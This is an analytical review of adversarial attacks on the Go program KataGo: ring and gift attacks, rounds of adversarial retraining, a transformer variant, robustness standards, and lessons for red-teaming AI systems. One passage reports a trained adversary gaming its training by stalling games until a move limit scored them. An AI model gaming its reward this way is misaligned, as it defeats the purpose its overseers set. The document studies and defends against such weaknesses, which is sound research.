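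Someone like him would have had no reason to attack the program. Most users probably felt the same, but some people clearly did look for weaknesses. The cheats who made bots pass wanted a higher rank. Another forum member recalled a bot that used an unusual opening called the Black Hole to win many games on a server for Go programs, and specialists could reportedly lead Leela Zero into a losing ladder.

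Some players therefore did have a motive. The cheats may have found the pass trick rather than the ring attack because it is much easier to discover by accident. A player passes, the bot passes too, and the wrong result appears at once. The ring attack works only after a long series of moves that look like mistakes.

#### People assumed that KataGo understood groups

Players learn early which groups are alive and which are dead, and strong play seems impossible without that knowledge. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author was sure that strong programs had learned it too. Anyone that sure would have seen no point in a plan that depends on the program failing to notice that a huge group is about to die.

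Only one person is on record as holding this belief, so attributing it to other players is a guess. KataGo's normal play would certainly have encouraged it, since the program regularly judges ordinary groups correctly. Some people were more sceptical. RobertJasiek wrote that humans wish AI had a human-like understanding of the game, but that it doesn't and may have gaps in different places from ours. He suggested looking for those gaps with anything out of the ordinary, including unusual rules, ko fights, capturing races and the shapes of groups. But he wrote this after the attack had become public, and his list shows how many other ideas a person might have tried before rings.

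#### What changed in November 2022

The best evidence for choosing between these explanations is how quickly people copied the attack. Within weeks of seeing the adversary's games, a 5 kyu player had beaten a KataGo bot. Many thousands of people had been strong enough to do so for years, but they had lacked the idea and the knowledge that it would work if they kept going.

This favours the feedback explanation most. The published games showed people that a position could look lost for more than a hundred moves and then suddenly be won, which KataGo's evaluation had hidden. But the news also gave people a reason to attack KataGo and destroyed their confidence that it understood groups. These changes all happened at once, so their timing cannot show how much each contributed.

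### Finding, executing and extending an attack

Wang and colleagues also wrote four simple attack programs by hand, based on the trained adversary's behaviour. Two were the random and edge-playing programs that could beat some KataGo networks when those networks played without search. The third placed its stones in a spiral from the edge inwards, and the fourth played mirror Go. All four failed against the patched KataGo even when it played without search, except that the mirror program very occasionally won.

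The team takes this as evidence that the cyclic adversary had learned a relatively sophisticated exploit. That seems fair, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether people could have invented the attack. The hand-written programs imitate the look of the pass adversary's games, with stones scattered along the edge, and none tries to build a ring and surround it. A program that follows Pelrine's steps would be a better test, but the team does not report trying one. The failure of the four programs does show that strange play alone was not enough to beat KataGo, and that an attacker had to know which kind would work.

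Once people knew that, online players found new configurations of rings on their own that KataGo misjudged, and these positions became part of its training, according to Tseng and colleagues. An expert could later attack even retrained versions by hand.

Players on the Online Go Server forum also began to look for the limits of the weakness. One suggested a general method, in which the attacker lets KataGo build a very large group whose only eyes are big spaces containing the attacker's own dead stones. KataGo would then assume those stones were dead while the attacker filled liberties from outside. This theory leaves out the ring, which Wu considered essential, but the player used it to kill a large group. Another member noticed the opposite mistake in a game where the adversary had the ring-shaped group. Instead of killing it, KataGo started a complicated ko or played elsewhere. Wu replied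 that a network that has not learned a concept will usually make errors in both directions.

Extending the attack was easier than finding it because players no longer had to win a whole game to test an idea. They could set up a ring on an analysis board, work out for themselves whether it was dead, and compare their answer with KataGo's evaluation. A mistake showed up within minutes. Anyone could have run the same test since KataGo's release, but before November 2022 players had little reason to try it on a ring.

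## December 2022 to May 2024: KataGo trains on the known positions

Wu began repairing KataGo before the paper on the cyclic attack came out. In mid-December 2022 he changed the official training run so that roughly 0.08 per cent of self-play games started with a ring on the board. Tseng and colleagues call this method positional adversarial training.

KataGo plays both sides of these games, without the adversary, starting from positions in which the attack is under way. Its network learns from the search and the final result as usual. If the ring dies, its owner usually loses, and training lowers the network's estimate of the owner's chances in similar positions.

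Wu picked the starting positions by hand from games in the cyclic adversary's training run. According to a message that Wang and colleagues reproduce, he then spent several hours adding contrasting examples. In these, the same ring had a different number of liberties or of the false-looking but real eyes found in a two-headed dragon. A network trained only on dying rings could learn to treat every ring as dead, but it has to take liberties and eyes into account to evaluate the contrasting examples correctly.

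He kept the share small to protect KataGo's strength in normal games, where large rings hardly ever occur. In the same message he called the share tiny and wondered whether it would have any effect. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players contributed more positions.

Wu could probably have used a larger share of adversarial data. In short trials with the 2022 network, Tseng and colleagues found that training on 10 per cent adversarial data did not reduce general strength, although 20 per cent or more often did. But they were willing to give up some ordinary strength for robustness, while Wu was developing a program that people use to play and study Go.

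### What the network learned

Wu described the early progress in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. In one of his examples, White can kill a ring only by starting with a surprising move, then filling liberties, playing back inside after Black captures three stones, and filling more liberties. The network had to learn these later steps before it could rate the first move as good.

That took about 21 successive versions of the network. The next version began to give the first move a higher probability, and the search then needed around 500 visits to find it, down from around 5,000. Wu thought much older versions might have missed it even with ten million visits, because they misjudged several moves in a row.

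The value network learned more slowly than the policy network. Wu tested it on rings that should live, where the owner's chance of winning should have been above 90 per cent. Many of its estimates fell sharply partway through training because the network had, in his words, "over-learned" that rings die. He hoped further training would correct this. After two months he wrote in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* (later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*) that the predictions were still improving with each new network, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn.

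A forum member asked whether KataGo was only learning fixes for individual cases. Wu saw arguments on both sides. KataGo would need more than one insight, because a ring changes which shapes count as eyes. But his graphs showed the estimates for many test positions rising and falling together, as they would if the network were revising a few general concepts.

He also compared KataGo to an amateur who practises a type of problem and then doesn't meet it for several hundred games. When the problem comes up in a slightly different form, the amateur may miss it, yet still be able to solve the original exercise. Test positions similar to the training examples could not rule out the same failure in KataGo.

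### The original adversary stops winning

The training worked against the adversary that had supplied the positions. Just before the training began, the adversary won all 50 games against KataGo's newest large network, which used 200 visits. Wang and colleagues later tested the adversary against a network of the same design from May 2023. It won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9 per cent) when the network played without search, none of 50 when the network used 32 visits, and none of 400 when it used 1,600.

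Five months of ordinary training could also have made KataGo stronger, but years of it had not removed the weakness. KataGo networks of different designs improved about equally for a given amount of new training data, so the defence did not depend on one design.

### The adversary trains again

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by training it further against the defended networks, first a version from early 2023 and then the May network, with up to 2,048 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) against the May network with 4,096 visits. With 100,000 visits, KataGo still lost 7 of 40 games (17.5 per cent), though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 per cent.

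The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but *Early adversarial training* notes that the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* had imagined a similar shift. If KataGo could not recognise rings in general, he thought it might learn to guard against them in one corner, and the adversary would then build them in another. He also expected KataGo to forget each old defence as it learned the next, but this did not happen in the official training run, which kept the old positions.

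Fine-tuning also cut the adversary's win rate against its original victim, the 2022 network, from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent at 4,096 visits. An attacker that had improved overall would have kept winning those games, so the adversary had partly switched from exploiting one set of KataGo's mistakes to exploiting another. The drop does not show how much KataGo's weakness had changed, because the adversary's small network may also have forgotten moves that no longer worked against its new opponents.

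A successful attack on KataGo now took more compute. The original adversary had reached a win rate of 94 per cent against 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. Fine-tuning a finished adversary took nearly as much compute but reached only half that win rate. Two crashes wasted some of the compute, and the team stopped for a conference deadline while the win rate was still rising. Wang and colleagues roughly guessed from the win-rate curve that reaching 90 per cent would take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought that with much more training on rings, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much compute to be practical.

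The defence needed very little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's whole training run used about 2,800 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2023. If a game with a ring takes about as much compute as any other, these games account for roughly ten of those GPU-days. Wu's harder problem was knowing which positions to include.

### The December 2023 network

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long as the May network. They trained the fine-tuned adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days against official networks, switching to newer ones as they came out. The adversary then won 65 per cent of its games against the December network with 4,096 visits and 27 per cent with 65,536.

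This adversary builds nearly the same pattern of stones inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, which limited the adversary to a narrower method.

Pelrine's experience supports this. *Positional adversarial training* reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to copy the method and beat the December network with 512 visits. In several failed games he completed nearly all the steps, but KataGo responded to the danger in time. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off valuable stones attached to the ring, and the same move filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture those stones. It could still have saved the ring and kept a large lead, but it played elsewhere.

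### The gift attack

The team also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, which could beat KataGo without search but did not yet rely on rings, and trained it against the December network. This produced the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and brings a dead group back to life.

The attack depends on positional superko, the rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. In a simplified example, KataGo has a stone on the middle of three neighbouring points in a row, and the other two are empty. The adversary's stones surround the left and middle points, and KataGo's surround the right one.

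1. KataGo plays on the left point. It now has two connected stones whose only liberty is the right point. This is the gift.
2. The adversary plays on the right point and captures both stones. Its new stone has one liberty, the middle point.
3. KataGo would like to recapture by playing in the middle. But that would leave one KataGo stone in the middle and the other two points empty, exactly as before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
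4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary then fills the middle point, and the left point becomes an eye.

If the adversary's group already has another eye, it is now alive. KataGo could have prevented this by playing the point on the right instead of the one on the left, connecting its middle stone to the stones around it.

KataGo can still escape after the gift if it has a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer. The threat and the answer change the board, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. Under a variant called situational superko, KataGo could recapture immediately, because a repeated board is illegal only if the same player is to move.

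Tseng and colleagues found the mistake strange because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its input marks the moves those rules forbid. Even without superko, the gift would only waste a move, because KataGo's recapture would return the board to its position before the gift, with the adversary to play.

*Positional adversarial training* shows a sample game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so offering stones there again would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo did so at move 344, and the adversary had its second eye three moves later. KataGo made the same mistake on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

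The gift adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December network with 512 visits, enough for superhuman play, but did much worse when the network searched more. Pelrine successfully copied the attack against KataGo without search. Several human attempts against KataGo with 256 and 512 visits failed because it never offered the gift.

The adversary learned to exploit a flaw in its own training by prolonging games with ko fights until they reached a limit of about 900 moves, when the training program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59 per cent of games ended this way. The team began to count these games as losses, and later gave them a worse penalty than any real loss, after which the stalling stopped.

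When Wu examined older KataGo networks, he found that they misjudged the same positions as the December one, which suggests that recent training had not created the weakness. This adversary rarely beat networks that weren't close to the December one, probably because it had only learned to lead one particular network into those positions.

### A larger ring

The team told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against KataGo with 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate with 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. This drop was faster than the one in 2023, which took several hundred million training steps.

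Tseng and colleagues returned to the 2023 adversary and fine-tuned it against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 56 per cent when KataGo used 65,536. It again captured a ring, but a larger, oblong one. In one game it surrounded the ring with groups that had plenty of liberties, which may have put the loss of the ring further beyond the reach of KataGo's search. By the time KataGo completed the ring at move 198, it could no longer save the stones, and it lost them at move 233.

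The new adversary also beat the December 2023 network, so the changes to training in February had not caused this weakness. It won 35 per cent of its games against that network at 65,536 visits, a higher share than the adversary that had trained specifically against that series of networks. Pelrine, too, found the larger ring easier to use, and he beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

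The table compares the attacks. "Added training" is the compute used to train each new adversary from its starting point, an earlier adversary, and "total" also includes the compute used to train that earlier adversary.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Added training (GPU-days) | Total (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ring training | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 2,223 |
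| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1 (no search) | 5.9% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1,600 | 0% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic, 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic with a fixed inner pattern | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic with a fixed inner pattern | 65,536 | 27% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
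| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 | about 1,860 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a fixed inner pattern | 4,096 | 3% | – | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% | – | about 1,860 |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 3,671 |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 293 | 3,671 |

*Beyond the Board* says that the new attacks took more compute to find than an attack on undefended KataGo. The compute totals support this for an attacker who starts from scratch. After only 750 GPU-days, an early version of the original adversary had won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and none of the later adversaries matched that.

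But an attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network, about a quarter of what the previous year's fine-tuning had used. The total compute for the attack did not rise relative to KataGo's own training either. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original adversary used about 10 per cent as much compute as its victim, and the one with the larger ring about 9 per cent.

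The extra ring training did not necessarily make KataGo easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the previous adversary learned slowly because it trained against so many networks in turn and happened to settle on a pattern that was hard to improve. Because there were only one or two training runs against each network, nobody knows how little compute a better-planned attack would have needed.

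## 2024 onwards: repeated rounds of defence and a different architecture

KataGo's official training stopped each attack it had examples of, but a new variant got through each time. Tseng and colleagues therefore tested two further defences. They retrained the 2022 network against one adversary after another for nine rounds, and built a Go program around a different kind of neural network. Cyclic attacks beat both programs, although the retrained program became much harder for a new attacker to beat when the program searched a lot.

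### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues used three standards for robustness that are more practical than requiring a program to be unbeatable, since no Go program plays perfectly.

The standard of human robustness requires that a program not lose through blunders a person would avoid. It is defined using a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and may, at any point, ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some moves for the program. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, such as a win instead of a loss.

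The observer chooses the moment because a person choosing it would need to foresee the program's mistakes or play better than the program all game. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which can spoil a cyclic attack by accident, but they stop doing this as they improve.

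None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested met this standard. They estimate that an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time. The amateur would defend against most of the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring.

Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that achieves a given win rate against a victim, where the victim uses a fixed amount of compute per move and the adversary uses no more than that. Researchers can only find an upper limit, because somebody may discover a method that needs less compute. For instance, the 2,223 GPU-days used to train the original adversary are an upper limit on the training compute needed to win 97 per cent of games against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits.

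An attacker could use the same resources as KataGo's developers to train an equally strong program and win half the games. An attack is interesting only if it takes far fewer resources. This standard also assumes that the attacker cannot copy the victim's weights, since a copy would win half the games with no training.

The last standard, inference-compute robustness, is about whether a program can correct its mistakes when it has more time. Tseng and colleagues measure how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as it searches more, and compare this with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs more search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy, it lacks this robustness. They describe this standard as the most speculative of the three.

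### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Iterated adversarial training began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. The victim trained on a mixture of games, 18 per cent against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82 per cent against itself. The researchers stopped when its win rate against the adversary no longer rose.
2. They froze the new victim and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games at a chosen level of search or had used up its compute.

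Wu had picked ring positions by hand for KataGo's official training. Here the victim played whole games against the adversary, which is less efficient because most moves come before the ring is in danger. But this method requires no knowledge of Go, so it could be repeated for many rounds and used in other games.

Games against the adversary made up 18 per cent of the total, far above Wu's few tenths of a per cent. They supplied only about 10 per cent of the training data, because the victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary. Even so, the victim lost some ordinary strength. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the ninth-round victim.

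Every adversary attacked a ring, but the stones it placed inside the ring changed from round to round.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | The adversary's stones inside the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Small living group |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Very large group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Small group at the edge of the adversary's own area |
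| 5 | 12 | 862 | As in round 4 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | As in round 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Group with kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | Group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Small diamond |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The victim programs quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of their games against the latest adversary when they used 256 visits, but then lost to a new arrangement of stones. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them.

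With at least 16 visits, each victim usually also beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. This was partly luck, because the program that selects training data happened to keep the games from all previous rounds. But the victims rarely won every game, even though their opponents played terribly by ordinary standards, and they still lost often when they used very little search.

The final victim was tested against the ninth adversary, which it had never trained against. The adversary won 59 per cent of its games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when the victim used 65,536. In its own training, the adversary had never faced a victim using more than 512 visits.

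Tseng and colleagues put the ninth adversary's compute at 26 per cent of the victim's, or 7,337 GPU-days against 28,296. Both totals include the first eight rounds of adversaries, which the victim needed for its training, so most of the adversary's total is also counted in the victim's. The last step alone took 1,005 GPU-days, but an outside attacker would not have the earlier adversaries, which had trained against victims that nobody else could play.

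### New attackers

To imitate an outside attacker, the team trained two more adversaries against the final victim without exposing them to the intermediate ones. The atari adversary started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift attack but still ended up capturing rings.

This attack uses a shape called a bamboo joint, which is two pairs of stones separated by a one-line gap with two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner plays on the other and connects the pairs, so players normally consider the shape very secure. The adversary gets the victim to build a long ring that includes several bamboo joints, surrounds it, and leaves many of its own stones in atari. It then plays into one of the joints. The victim connects as usual, which fills the ring's last useful liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could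 have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

Training of the stalling adversary started from the finished original adversary. The stalling adversary passes on its first few moves and then builds a different kind of ring. When it plays Black, the victim could win through komi by answering the first pass with another pass, but a KataGo setting prevented this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think that training without the setting would have produced some other cyclic attack.

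| Adversary | Total compute (GPU-days) | Share of victim's compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The defence failed at 512 visits, where the victim is already far stronger than any human in ordinary games. The atari adversary won more than 60 per cent of its games against the victim at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. Even without any search of its own, it won 13 per cent of its games against the victim at 512 visits, so it was not winning by searching more than its victim.

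At 4,096 visits, however, the nine rounds made a large difference. The original adversary had won 94 per cent of its games against the 2022 network with that much search, after 1,206 GPU-days. The atari adversary used slightly more compute and won 4 per cent against the final victim. Someone who ran the final victim with a lot of search would have been much safer from a new attacker with a similar compute budget.

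It is hard to say how long the gain would last. Both new adversaries had stopped improving by the end and may have reached their limit, but the original adversary had also stalled before its breakthrough. The ninth adversary's wins show that the final victim has weaknesses that persist even when it searches deeply, so a new attacker with more compute or a better starting point might find them.

The researchers could not identify what makes an attack work against deep search. Adversaries that started from one already successful against deep search often did better, perhaps because they kept what was useful in the old method. But of two adversaries with similar starts of this kind, the one that captured a larger ring in 2024 succeeded and the stalling one failed.

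The nine rounds also compare well with KataGo's official defence. Without further training, the ninth adversary won 36 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits. The adversary trained to beat the December network won only 5 per cent against the final victim. This suggests that the final victim had learned more about rings than the official network, but the ninth adversary had also received more training and may just be better at attacking.

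### A network without a convolutional backbone

Wu had suggested that KataGo miscounts a ring's liberties because its network passes information only between neighbouring points. To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of the network with a vision transformer, which adapts the design behind large language models to images. It divides the board into two-by-two patches of points. For each patch, every layer calculates how much weight to give each of the other patches, then combines information from all of them. Information about a liberty on the far side of a ring can therefore reach any stone within a single layer.

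The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training recipe, but used none of its games. Their program learned from self-play, first with a network of 4 layers, then 8, and finally 16. They report 563 GPU-days of training compute, which is an estimate for an efficient run. The actual training used 1,247 because they had chosen an unnecessarily slow number format.

Transformers were less suited to Go than convolutional networks. A small convolutional network trained for comparison became about as strong as the 8-layer transformer with less compute. The 16-layer transformer needed 32,768 visits to reach an estimated Elo of 3,863, just below the human record of 3,877. With 65,536 visits, its estimated Elo was 3,974.

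Three games against professionals roughly support these estimates. The program used 65,536 visits in each game and searched 64 lines in parallel, which probably weakened it by a little over 100 rating points. *Vision transformer*, a page of the project's website, reports that the program beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan professional, by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4 dan professional, won his first game after playing the Flying Dagger, the opening that had troubled earlier programs. He agreed to avoid it in the second game and lost by four points. Li had only five minutes plus overtime for each game, and three games are too few to tell whether the program played at the level of a strong professional or of the best player in the world, but they do show that it was strong enough for the test.

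The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer with 512 visits, without having trained against it. Even that rate is notable because this adversary loses to beginners. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78 per cent of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

One sample game raises doubt about how easily people could defend themselves. The adversary had formed its inner group by move 49, and the transformer completed the ring around it at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, which is the defence that Tseng and colleagues recommend to humans. But the adversary played back into the empty space, built a new inner group, and captured the ring at move 335. According to *Vision transformer*, the transformer could have saved the ring until move 283, so an attentive player would have had more than 20 moves to deal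 with the second group. The advice is sound, but a player who follows it has to keep watching the ring afterwards.

Including the original adversary's training, this attack took more than four and a half times as much compute as training the transformer. The additional training alone took almost three quarters as much as training the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but gives little indication of how much compute an attacker would need to exploit a fully trained one.

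#### What the transformer test rules out

A Go program can have the weakness without a convolutional backbone. *Vision transformer* rules out convolutions as the root cause, but that is a little too strong, because several causes could work together. Convolutions may make the problem somewhat worse, since the convolutional network in the comparison became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did.

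Wu could still be right about the faulty count despite this result, because a transformer could also learn to add up liberties without keeping track of which ones it has already counted. It can combine information from the whole board, but it will learn to do so correctly only if self-play rewards it.

The transformer remained very vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards, where the whole ring is shorter. This is evidence against the explanation that its 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring. The researchers also built a position on an 11 by 11 board that it misjudged. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly.

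These results make it unlikely that a few more layers would help. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. Longer training might also help, since the transformer received less than 3 per cent of the compute used to train the 2022 KataGo network. However, both the transformer and the convolutional network became more vulnerable as they grew stronger, and neither showed any sign of improving later.

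A mixed design gives some reason to think that architecture still matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On recorded games by the cyclic adversary, the attack's average probability of success fell from about 70 to 24 per cent. But that adversary had not trained against the mixed network. KataGo's official defence had also stopped the old adversary completely, but a fine-tuned version then beat it.

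### Which attacks a person could repeat

Pelrine beat the transformer at the same setting the professionals had faced, and found this the easiest of the new attacks to carry out. He had his inner group in place by move 56 and gave the stones outside the ring plenty of liberties. The transformer could not escape at the last moment by capturing some of those stones, so it had to detect the danger early. By move 208 it could no longer save the ring.

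His wins against the December 2023 network had been harder, especially the one with the fixed inner pattern, in which his decisive threat against the ring also threatened something else. KataGo chose the same losing reply in that position with 4,096 visits, so he thinks a person could make the attack work against more search.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest why the gift attack worked for him only when KataGo did not search. The attack requires KataGo to rate that part of the board highly enough to play there, but not to search the two or three further moves that would reveal the result. A person cannot balance these requirements precisely. A cyclic attack avoids this problem because the attacker can always try to put the capture further away.

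Tseng and colleagues report no human win against the final victim of the nine rounds. They do not report a series of failed attempts either, so the lack of a reported win is not evidence that people cannot beat it.

### Why the weakness survived

The simplest explanation is that cyclic attacks vary more than the training examples did. The adversary can change the size of the ring, its position, and the stones inside it, and nine rounds covered only a few of these combinations. If this is the whole problem, enough examples should solve it.

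A less hopeful explanation is that the victim networks never learned what the examples of the attack have in common. A network can stop losing to one adversary by learning that a certain arrangement of inner stones is dangerous, without learning to count the liberties of a ring. Each new arrangement would then need its own correction, and there might be no end to them.

One result seems to favour the second explanation. The researchers tested the victims from each round against an adversary that none of them had played, which had been trained to beat the December 2023 network. The victims' defence improved up to the fourth round but not after it. If they had been building a general understanding of rings, the later rounds should have helped too.

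But the later rounds may have taught the victims little. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did badly whenever their victims used 16 or more visits, and the researchers doubted that training against such weak opponents was useful. The victims also received little additional training. All nine rounds together took 282 GPU-days, about 1.3 per cent of the compute used to train the network they started from. A network that had spent years learning the wrong method might need much more training to replace it, even with good examples.

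Self-play is a good explanation for the weakness. Wu argued in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that self-play produced too few rings to reward a method that works in general. Tseng and colleagues add that self-play may not push a program to explore such positions when its only opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way. The transformer's defeat strengthens this explanation, because the transformer shared KataGo's training method but not its backbone. The evidence is not conclusive, because the transformer experiment did not include a program trained in another way, and the cause could lie in deep learning more generally.

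The rarity of rings explains much less of what happened afterwards. In the nine rounds, almost a fifth of the games were against an opponent that tried to form rings, so the victims encountered plenty of them. But those rings lacked variety, partly because finding attacks took so much compute. The adversaries used about 18 times as much compute as the victims, and the project ended when its compute ran out.

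That ratio is partly an accident, because in the fourth round the adversary trained for 420 GPU-days against intermediate opponents that the team later thought it could have skipped. Without that training, the ratio would still have been nearly 17 to 1. A defender who needs this much compute for every new example will probably stop long before the examples run out, whichever of the two explanations is right.

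To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train a victim on more and more kinds of ring while holding back one kind for testing. If its errors on that kind kept falling as they added others, the main problem would be a lack of variety in training. If the errors stopped falling, the network would probably be learning cases one by one.

### Untested remedies

*Adversarial policies in Go* treats the ability to stop a known attack with few resources as the one encouraging result. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and suggest finding more efficient ways to generate them.

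One approach, latent adversarial training, makes small changes to the numbers inside the network to cause a mistake, rather than searching for real games that cause one. It then trains the network to avoid the mistake despite the changes. In Go, this could imitate the false impression that a ring is safe without an adversary that knows how to build one. But the changes might not resemble anything that happens on a real board, so the network could become robust against changes that don't matter in play.

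Another approach would search for bad positions directly. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tests a method called MADRID on a simulated football game. It makes small changes to a collection of starting situations, sorted by features such as the position of the ball, and keeps those where the tested program does worst relative to another program given the same start. This requires no newly trained adversary and favours variety, which the nine rounds lacked. Go would need different features, perhaps the size and location of a ring, which someone would have to think of first. The method also doesn't show how an opponent could reach the positions it finds, although that matters less to a defender than to an attacker.

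Tseng and colleagues also propose changing self-play. A method called PSRO keeps a population of programs, calculates how to mix them, and trains a new program to beat the mixture. The new program then joins the population. KataGo normally plays only against itself, whereas under PSRO a program that aims for rings would stay available as an opponent. But each new program has to find a weakness in the others, the step that took so much computation in the nine rounds.

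DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, learns by a form of self-play that aims to approximate an equilibrium, in which no opponent could exploit it. Stratego is even larger than Go, so Go's size alone need not prevent such a method from working. It is unclear whether the method would remove a weakness that occurs in fewer than one game in a thousand, and nobody appears to have tried it on a Go program of KataGo's strength.

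The remaining proposal is to let the victim learn while people are using it. Every adversary so far has faced a frozen opponent, which made the same mistakes through hundreds of thousands of games. A victim that trained on its recent losses would keep changing, which could protect a program that runs on a company's servers, where the company sees every game. It would do little for KataGo, because an attacker can download a network, train against it in private, and use the finished attack before anyone can respond.

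### KataGo since May 2024

No published work appears to have tested the cyclic attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so the published win rates for the larger ring describe a network that is more than two years old. KataGo also began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because their software would have needed more work to run them.

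KataGo's software had reached version 1.18.1 by late August 2026, and its networks now include transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the strongest of these gives significantly better analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The company is describing its own product, and its claims concern ordinary games.

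Given the 2024 experiment, the new networks can't be assumed safe just because they are transformers. But they may not fail in the same way, since the experimental transformer was much weaker and had no special training on rings. The introduction to Go Magic's interview with Wu, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with, but gives no win rates.

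Games against the old adversaries would not settle the question, because KataGo has trained on positions from several of them. Researchers would have to train an adversary against one of the new networks and see how much compute that takes.

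## What the case implies for red-teaming

If nobody reports a ring attack on KataGo's newest networks, that will be only weak evidence that they are safe, because for years nobody reported one on the older networks either. The same problem arises in red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures before others encounter them. Developers may trust a system too readily because experienced users have found nothing seriously wrong with it.

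### What a lack of reports is worth

The value of such evidence depends on how likely people were to find a weakness if there was one. Let p be the probability that a system has a serious weakness, before anyone has used it, and d the probability that its users would find the weakness if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability of a weakness becomes

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the probability of a system having such a weakness is 0.5 before we consider what its users have found. If users would find nine out of ten such weaknesses, the fact that they have reported none lowers the probability to about 0.09, but only to about 0.47 if they would find one in ten.

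The argument from KataGo is that d can be low even when many skilled people use a system for years. Some of the argument's premises are better supported than others.

Users were certainly able to exploit the weakness, since a 5 kyu player did so within weeks of seeing the adversary's games.

If Wu's memory is right, he had already found part of a serious failure without recognising how serious it was. A red team could therefore review old reports of odd behaviour and ask whether somebody could cause it on purpose.

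Most people used KataGo to play and study, not to look for weaknesses, and nobody appears to have paid strong players to spend months attacking it. The case compares ordinary use with a directed search by a machine, so it cannot show how well a directed search by people would have done.

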